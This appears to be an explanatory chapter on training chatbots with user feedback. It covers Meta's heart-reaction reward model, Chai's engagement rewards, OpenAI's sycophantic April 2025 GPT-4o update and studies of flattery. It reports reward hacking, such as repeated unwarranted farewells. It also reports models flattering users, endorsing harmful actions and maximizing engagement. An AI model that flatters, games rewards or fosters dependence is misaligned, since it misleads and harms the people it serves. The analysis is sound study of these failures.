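Critics worry that a personalized model will tell people what they want to hear, confirm their political views and learn too much about them. The evidence on flattery is mixed. Preference tuning made the models in *PRISM-X* more sycophantic, but the effect was measured across pooled and personal tuning together, so a shared model doesn't avoid the problem.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the effects of personalization on users. The study was done at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in personalized products. For five days, 992 people talked about relationships to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, had their answers to a survey, or had no personal information. Personalization didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions. The rate at which people revealed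 personal details grew slightly faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, although they didn't report sharing more. The chatbots received the personal information as text and weren't tuned on each person's preferences. Five days is also too short to rule out slower changes.

On political views, Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which arguments tailored to a person were little more persuasive than untailored ones, and another in which messages matched to people's psychology were more persuasive. Neither study tested whether years of using an agreeable assistant would entrench someone's opinions. A single model for everyone isn't neutral either, since the models in Zhang and colleagues' survey leaned strongly towards one set of values. A developer can also limit what varies between users. For example, the shoe shop could adapt the length of its answers to each customer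 and still give everyone the same refund period.

Privacy is harder to protect, because personalization requires a record that links one person's judgements over time. PRISM replaced names with codes, but acknowledges that conversations about values and controversies remain sensitive. Participants in *PRISM-X* found methods based on explicit ratings or stated wishes more acceptable (74 out of 100 on average) than methods that infer tastes from sources such as chat history or psychological traits (53). Asking people directly therefore has an advantage even when inference predicts their choices equally well.

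## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

Meta has tuned its chatbot, Meta AI, on a reaction that users leave unprompted, whereas researchers paid PRISM's participants to rate every answer they saw. Meta AI's users can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, and a few do. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts, used its scores to tune a language model, and tested the result on the chatbot's users. They argue that annotators judge by priorities researchers wrote down, which may differ from what users want.

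### Why hearts

The team compared hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down to find a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. It used retention as a proxy for satisfaction, defined as whether a new user was active at some point 8 to 14 days after their first day.

A logistic regression estimated how the odds of returning (the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning) varied with the share of first-day messages that drew each reaction. It held other factors constant, including how many prompts a person sent on the first day and how often they asked for images.

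| Reaction | Change in the odds of returning when its share is 10 percentage points higher |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs up | +5% |
| Thumbs down | −7% |

Suppose 40% of new users return, so the odds of returning are 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. For users with 10 points more hearts, the odds are 0.67 × 1.08 = 0.72, so about 42% return. All three results are statistically significant, but Han and colleagues don't report whether the difference between hearts and thumbs up is significant. They also read examples and found that hearts tended to go to encouraging replies.

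### Learning from a rare signal

With hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, a million messages chosen at random would contain about 1,000. The team instead built a dataset of a million examples in which 10%, or 100,000, had hearts. Each example holds up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply and the user's verdict. The reward model, based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gives each reply a probability q of a heart. Training minimizes this loss:

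loss = −log q if the reply got a heart, −log(1 − q) if it didn't

This produces probabilities that are right for the training data and much too high for real conversations. In the training data, the odds of a heart are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. In real use they are 1 to 999. The extra hearts therefore multiply the odds by 999 / 9 = 111, and dividing by 111 undoes the effect:

real odds = q / (1 − q) ÷ 111

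| Score q | Real probability of a heart |
|---|---|
| 2.2% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

So a reply with a score of 50% is very unlikely to get a heart. The correction never changes which of two replies ranks higher, so it makes no difference when a developer only needs the best of several candidates. But it can change which model has the higher average. If one model's two replies score 50% and 2% and another's score 30% and 25%, the second model has the higher average before the correction. After it, the first model's average is higher, at 0.46% against 0.34%, and that model would collect more hearts.

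The team tested the reward model on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. Given one reply that got a heart and one that didn't, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with reply length (0.10), so it largely avoided the usual bias towards long replies.

Users also give a heart to a single reply, with no rejected alternative to compare it with. To test how much this reduces accuracy, Han and colleagues took Anthropic's comparison data, kept one reply from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single replies was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on whole pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. This is encouraging, but the labels came from raters who had compared two replies, whereas a user may give a heart in response to the whole conversation.

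Heart reactions had two weaknesses that more data would not fix. People seldom leave a heart on a refusal, so the reward model scored refusals low even when refusing was right. The team tried to remove such examples with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they left the examples in and relied on a separate safety reward. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

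### Predicting hearts before a release

A company can use such a reward model to test new versions of a chatbot before any user sees them. Han and colleagues took ten earlier versions, none of them tuned directly for hearts, and had the reward model score their replies to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests.

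With only ten versions, a correlation of 0.95 is compatible with a true value between about 0.80 and 0.99. Even at 0.80, the score would be useful for stopping a release that users are likely to react to less warmly. The team recommends using the score alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because alone it would give too much weight to a positive tone. The team also warns that slower outcomes, such as retention, are much harder to predict from individual replies.

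A reward model's predictions are harder to trust once a developer tunes a model on its scores, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The scores of the two tuned models described below rose by 18% and 33%, while their heart-reaction rates in live use rose by 9.7% and 28%. The reward model ranked the two models correctly but overstated both gains.

### Three rewards at once

The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It was trained on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own set of prompts. For each prompt the policy wrote four replies, and training made the highest-scoring one more probable, with a penalty for drift. The helpfulness and safety reward models were trained on raters' comparisons. The team fixed the helpfulness weight at 0.7 and the safety weight at 0.3, and varied only the weight on users' heart reactions.

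| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores matter in a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula. Adding 10 points to every score would turn the 16% loss into about 2%. Win rates calculated from the formula give a better idea of the size. The baseline's reply should win about 52% of comparisons with the moderate model's, given a gap of 0.07 points, and about 56% with the aggressive model's,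 given a gap of 0.25. These win rates are rough estimates because the scores are averages over many prompts.

### The A/B test, recomputed

Meta randomly assigned users to the three models and counted hearts, with at least a million prompts in each group. At a base rate of 0.1%, the baseline gets 1,000 hearts per million prompts, the moderate model about 1,097 and the aggressive model 1,280.

Two identical models would also get different numbers of hearts by chance. For rare events that happen independently, the typical chance variation in a count is about its square root. The standard error, the typical chance variation in the gap between two counts, is the square root of their sum. Dividing the observed gap by it gives z:

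z = (hearts for the new model − hearts for the baseline) / √(sum of both)

| | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Extra hearts | 97 | 280 |
| Standard error | 46 | 48 |
| z | 2.12 | 5.87 |
| Probability of a gap this large by chance | 3.4% | 0.0000004% |
| 95% range for the true gain | 1% to 19% | 19% to 37% |

By convention, researchers call a result significant if z is above 1.96, which happens by chance less than 5% of the time. The moderate model's z is barely above this threshold. These figures agree with those Han and colleagues report, and both sets were calculated assuming that each prompt is independent of the others.

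But Meta randomized users, and one user sends many prompts. Suppose the baseline's 1,000 hearts came from 100 enthusiasts who left ten each. The moderate model's lead of 97 hearts would then be about ten extra enthusiasts, while chance would typically produce a gap of about 14. The z-score would fall from 2.12 to 0.67, and the lead would be almost no evidence of a real difference between the models.

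The real test is probably less extreme. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give a formula for the simple case in which every user sends the same number of prompts, m:

true variance = variance assuming independence × (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if a user's reactions are unrelated to one another and 1 if each user always reacts in the same way. With 20 prompts per user and a correlation of only 0.02, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by 38%. The moderate model's z then drops to 1.80, which is no longer significant, and the aggressive model's drops to 5.0, which still is. Any increase in variance above about 17% would make the moderate result insignificant, while the aggressive result would remain significant unless the variance grew about ninefold.

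In practice some people chat far more than others, which adds uncertainty. In a simulation with groups of very different sizes, Deng and colleagues found that the standard error was 0.0090, while the calculation that assumed independence gave 0.0052. Their remedy is to add up each user's reactions and prompts, then use the variation between users to estimate the uncertainty in the ratio of the two averages. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) reports that this approach is especially popular because it needs little computing.

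Bakshy and Eckles (2013), researchers at Facebook, as Meta was then called, had shown how serious the problem can be in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*. They split users into groups that received exactly the same product and tested for differences between them. A sound method should produce a significant difference in 5% of such tests. On two weeks of search data, the method that treated every observation as independent produced one in nearly half. This false positive rate grew with the length of the test because the same people kept returning. Grouping the data by user brought it back to about 5%.

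### Learning to say goodbye

The tuned models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but the length of their replies hardly changed. The rate of heart reactions grew most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. The models also said goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate model and 2.8% in the aggressive one.

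People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, but not that those conversations were ending anyway. The policy then said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. It answered one user's greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting, and when another typed gibberish, the aggressive model said goodbye turn after turn.

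The word "bye" accounts for little of the 28% gain. If messages with "bye" get twice as many hearts as others, raising their share by 2.1 percentage points would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone or farewells in other words. This makes reward hacking harder to measure, because it's harder to decide how much cheerfulness is too much than to count a word.

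Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive model, since the moderate one didn't repeat its farewells. But the moderate model already showed more than half of the increase in "bye", and both tuned models ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. A support bot that stops asking questions may fail a customer whose first message was unclear. The team found that trying several weights was effective in limiting the problem. For future work, they suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score, so that a goodbye would count only where it made sense.

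### Do hearts measure satisfaction?

The A/B test shows that the aggressive model received more hearts, and because assignment was random, the tuning probably caused this. The evidence that users were more satisfied is weaker, because it rests on a correlation between hearts and retention. Sociable people may both leave more hearts and return more often, whatever the chatbot writes. Controlling for the number of prompts on the first day removes some differences between users, but not differences in temperament or in their reasons for using the chatbot.

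Even if hearts caused people to return, the benefit would be tiny. The regression estimate is for a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with hearts, but the 28% gain raised this share by only 0.028 points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. At the estimated rate, that would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02%. If 40% of users returned before, 40.005% would return now.

Meta could have checked this more directly by comparing how many users came back in each randomly assigned group. Han and colleagues report hearts for these groups but not retention, which they list with trust among the signals to explore next. They do not claim to optimize satisfaction itself, and they acknowledge that reward hacking may please users briefly at the expense of long-term use.

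Hearts also come mainly from conversations involving emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who asks about a refund period and gets the right answer may be satisfied without leaving a heart. Some factual answers do receive hearts, but only because the user believed the answer was correct.

### Conversation length and return visits

Some companies skip reactions and aim directly at engagement, which is how much people use a product. An early example is Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) trained a small reward model on users' behaviour. The chatbot generated four replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

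They tried several ways to label replies as good or bad based on user behaviour. One labelled a reply good if the user kept talking afterwards, and labelled the last reply or last few replies before the user left bad. Another labelled a reply bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one. A thirty-day test compared versions of the chatbot using each signal, and one using both, with the same chatbot without a reward model.

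| A good reply is one after which the user | Change in average conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes in the last column are relative, so a 30% improvement on a return rate of 10% would bring it to 13%. They have a margin of about 4.5 points. The signal that produced the longest conversations produced the smallest gain in return visits, so conversation length was a poor guide to retention, even though both count as engagement.

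Meta's hearts favour replies that close a conversation, whereas Chai's first signal penalizes replies sent just before the user leaves. For the customer with leaking boots, a link to the repair form may solve the problem at once. If she then closes the chat, Chai's signal counts the best reply of the conversation as a failure. This matters less on an entertainment app, where a longer chat is more plausibly a better one, but even there users sometimes leave for reasons unrelated to the reply, such as needing to sleep.

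Conversation length also depends on more than the content of the replies. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. Half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but one in a thousand had more than 5,000. Because a few very long chats can dominate the average, the researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. They don't discuss safeguards for users.

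### Meta's character chatbots

Meta later described a more cautious system for the characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 versions of a model, eight of which they released between August 2024 and March 2025. They judged each release by two measures in a seven-day A/B test:

breadth = average over all users of (days with any activity ÷ days in the test)

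depth = total activity ÷ number of users with any activity

Suppose a group has three users. Over a week, one chats every day and sends 70 messages, another sends two messages on a single day, and the third never chats. Breadth is (7/7 + 1/7 + 0) / 3 = 0.38, and depth is 72 / 2 = 36 messages. If the second user stops chatting, breadth falls to 0.33 but depth rises to 70, so a company that looked only at depth would mistake the loss of an occasional user for an improvement.

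Nie and colleagues calculate their margins of error from totals for each user, which avoids the problem in the heart test. They report gains in seven of eight releases, but by their own margins of error, only four releases improved both measures significantly. Some of the gains came from new features such as image generation, which added 1.7% to breadth when it first appeared.

The main reward comes from trained annotators, who choose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict hearts, thumbs and whether a user continues the conversation within ten minutes, but decided not to use these predictions as reinforcement learning rewards. Users tended to press thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, which is the bias behind Meta AI's farewells. They also gave thumbs up to the final answer but not to useful clarifying questions.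 Some kinds of conversation attracted more positive reactions than others, so a model could predict reactions well by recognizing a romantic role-play, for example, without judging the reply. The team used predictions of thumbs up and of continued conversation only to help select example replies for supervised fine-tuning.

Relying on annotators didn't prevent overoptimization. Before each release, the team measured how often its reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's, on prompts from users and on prompts from internal testers.

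| Version | Preferred on users' prompts | Preferred on internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Version 12 had the best score on users' prompts but the worst results with users. The team attributed this to overfitting and decided that the reward model should prefer a new version no more than 65% of the time. Nie and colleagues write that later versions stayed within this limit. However, version 14 exceeded it on users' prompts and brought the largest gain in breadth. The 27-point gap between version 12's two scores looks like a better warning than the high score alone, though one failed release is little evidence for either.

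Newer prompts improved the model. When the team trained two copies that differed only in their prompts, the copy with prompts from conversations with the latest version had 10.6% more depth than the copy with older ones. Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 picked the annotators' choice in 60.8% of live test conversations from that batch, but in only 50.3% of those collected the next month, which is no better than guessing.

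Meta's safeguards for these characters mostly concern what the chatbot writes. Automatic classifiers block unsafe characters, prompts and replies, and people review uncertain cases. Each new model must pass tests in which staff try to provoke harmful answers. Filters remove identifying details before annotators see a conversation. The team also tracks needless refusals, preachy replies and overused emoji. In the A/B tests, extra chatting counts as a gain in both breadth and depth even when the user would rather chat less, and none of the listed measures covers loneliness, lost sleep or whether users think they spend too much time with the characters.

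## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Meta kept thumbs up out of the reinforcement learning for its characters because users' thumbs up clustered on messages expressing thanks or flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down to an update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become so sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

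### What went into the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. Its staff test many small changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. Reinforcement learning then uses several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update changed how OpenAI used user feedback, newer data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably added to the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

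OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the weights of the rewards or describes a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so it is impossible to say how much that data contributed to the problem.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. The model praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This quickly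 reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI started to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Four checks before the launch

OpenAI ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their tests weren't yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

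The safety tests could stop a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, such as someone who wants help with a weapon. They also covered high-stakes questions about suicide and health, but not well-meaning users with poor business plans.

Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these tests, and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Such impressions can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure, but not how often it occurs or how much harm it does.

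Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, comparing thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI had trained it partly on thumbs ratings, so more thumbs up mainly showed that the training had worked, and the test could not establish whether the model deserved them.

An A/B test also averages over users and can miss serious harm to a few of them. After a later model came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 100,000 people in each group would include about 70 such users per group. If a new version raised the number to 77, the difference of 7 would be smaller than the typical chance variation of about 12 (the square root of 70 + 77). OpenAI would also have had to count such cases, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries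 report that it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

### User metrics against expert judgement

The New York Times account adds detail about the decision, mostly from employees, some of them anonymous. The updated model was one of several candidates and became known internally as HH. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team.

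A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged the problem, unless the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

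OpenAI has confirmed that it had to weigh good evaluations and A/B results against testers' subjective doubts, and that it launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

There was a reasonable case for launching, since a few specialists can mistake their own taste for quality, and a company that lets them overrule its users may end up with a product only they enjoy. But thumbs, side-by-side choices and return visits can all rise when a model flatters people, so good results on all three were only weak evidence against the testers' specific objection. The launch also exposed hundreds of millions of people to the fault, whereas a delay would have postponed some improvements by a few weeks.

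### Why people approve of agreement

Suppose a customer of the shoe shop tells the chatbot that she is going to dry her wet leather boots on a hot radiator. The chatbot could call this a sensible plan or warn her that the heat can crack the leather. She believes the plan is sensible, so the first reply seems friendlier and more accurate to her. She may press thumbs up at once, and she is unlikely to change her vote when the leather cracks a month later. Meta's heart reactions had the same weakness.

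Raters who don't share the user's belief can also favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of that choice. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so the effect was modest. Truthful replies also had an advantage.

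A second test compared replies that endorsed 266 misconceptions with replies that corrected them. The preference model used to train Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the endorsement, but for the most convincing misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately severe, since each endorsement was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts.

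During reinforcement learning against this preference model, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But some forms of sycophancy declined when the researchers instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model. The models were also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so preferences can't be the only cause.

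### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct it. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another, the result is:

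share that agrees after training = p · e^(g/β) / (p · e^(g/β) + 1 − p)

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, g is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting the user, and β is the weight of the drift penalty. The share rises if g is positive and falls if g is negative. If the starting model almost always states the facts correctly whatever the user believes, p is close to zero and the share hardly changes.

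As with the shoe shop's brief answers, a slight preference can have a large effect. If raters choose the agreeing answer in 56 of 100 comparisons, g is 0.24. With β = 0.1, a model that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training would agree with 74% after perfect optimization, though real training stops short of that.

The same formula shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together, as OpenAI described. In this invented example, the main reward is 0.12 points higher for the warning about the radiator, and two training changes each reduce this lead by 0.08.

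| Training | Lead of the correcting answer | Answers that agree with the customer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 20% |
| Main reward only | 0.12 | 7% |
| With either change | 0.04 | 14% |
| With both changes | −0.04 | 27% |

Training makes the model less sycophantic than it was at the start if either change is made alone, but more sycophantic if both are made together. A developer who tested each change separately and had no test for sycophancy would miss this increase.

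Shapira and colleagues then measured g in publicly available reward models. For each factual question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This may help explain the mixed results with Claude 2.

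They also suspect that feedback is more biased when it comes from the person who wrote the prompt, because that person is more likely to share the misconception in it. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs up and thumbs down do come from the users who wrote the prompts.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) doubt that people generally prefer flattery. They work at Meta, which also trains on user feedback. They used a language model to rate how strongly each answer in three preference datasets validated the user, and to assess whether the user's claim deserved it.

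| Dataset | Preferred answer was more validating | Preferred answer was less validating | Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's preference data | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The two answers were equally validating in most pairs from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and in about 40% of those from Anthropic's data. Much of the preference for validation also came from cases where the user was right. A developer might therefore reduce sycophancy by choosing raters and prompts more carefully. But these findings don't rule out thumbs data as a cause of sycophancy. The preference for answers that validated mistaken moral claims was strongest in Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own prompts, which fits the suspicion of Shapira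 and colleagues. However, the datasets differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of them.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the radiator example, a penalty of 0.04 points would lower the share of such answers from 27% to 20%, the level before training. To apply the penalty, a developer needs a program that reliably recognizes the false belief and the agreement, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

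Replacing users with an LLM judge doesn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for "supportiveness", without mentioning sycophancy, and the criteria rewarded answers that validated the user's views. A small model trained on them agreed inappropriately about 6 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria for the opposite value. Across 20 values that the researchers picked because they seemed likely to have this effect, the average difference was 3 points. Another 20 values chosen at random had no consistent effect.

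### What flattering advice does to people

Sycophancy in personal advice is harder to measure than agreement with a factual error, because there is often no correct answer to compare with. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) used people's judgements as the standard. The study tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of prompts and counted how often they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

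When people responded to general requests for advice, they endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' average rate was 48% higher, apparently meaning percentage points. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that all these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. When users described harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

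The news site The Decoder describes one of the forum cases, in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was wrong. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that it wasn't wrong, called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park for having no bins.

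Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table compares people who got endorsement with people who got criticism.

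| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the reply's tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, varying the reply's supposed source | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Repairing the relationship included apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed the effect on people's judgement.

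The participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were about 13% more likely to return to it. A company that compared the two models by user ratings or expected return visits would choose the sycophantic one, even though it made people less willing to apologize.

The experiments don't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism, because no group received a neutral reply. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The study measured intentions after a single session, so it can't show how people would treat one another after months of such advice.

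### The case for listening to users

OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, such as a wrong answer, an ignored instruction or a needless refusal. Users also send far more varied requests than any team of testers can invent. The formal checks missed the fault in the April update, but user complaints and the company's own monitoring made it clear within two days.

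Users who prefer a warm chatbot aren't necessarily mistaken. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. When the company retired GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, a small group begged it to keep the model. Fortune (2026) quotes one of them, who wrote that other models say "I love you" but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". These users had presumably compared the models over months, so their judgement was more considered than a thumbs up on a single reply. Their judgement doesn't show that the attachment was good for them, though. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most. However, people who are already unhappy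 may also use it more.

In its GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 models, OpenAI let users choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings accommodate different tastes but don't control sycophancy. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement in a neutral, machine-like tone affected people's judgement as much as endorsement in a warm one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a study in which training models to be warm made them more sycophantic and could make them less accurate.

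### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as sycophancy, deception or unreliability, even when the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It said it would give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight in training.

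The rollback solved only part of the problem. OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had also received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. The thumbs reward in the April update can't explain behaviour that began earlier.

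User preferences had shaped GPT-4o in other ways. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, the blogger ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had trained the model on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. People involved in the training said that versions tuned heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

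Commercial pressure continued. Four employees said that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Return visits may reflect usefulness, as OpenAI argues, but HH had also scored well on that measure.

Newer models seem to be less sycophantic, although much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds by the company's own measure. It also cites researchers in New York and London, who found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce, which found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. By then,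 people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, though a link between long conversations and harm doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from several companies on about 3,300 messages that tempt a model to agree when it shouldn't. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so high rates are avoidable. Adding a short profile of the user raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o Mini. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can contribute to sycophancy. The profiles and messages were artificial, so the rates don't show how often these models flatter real users.

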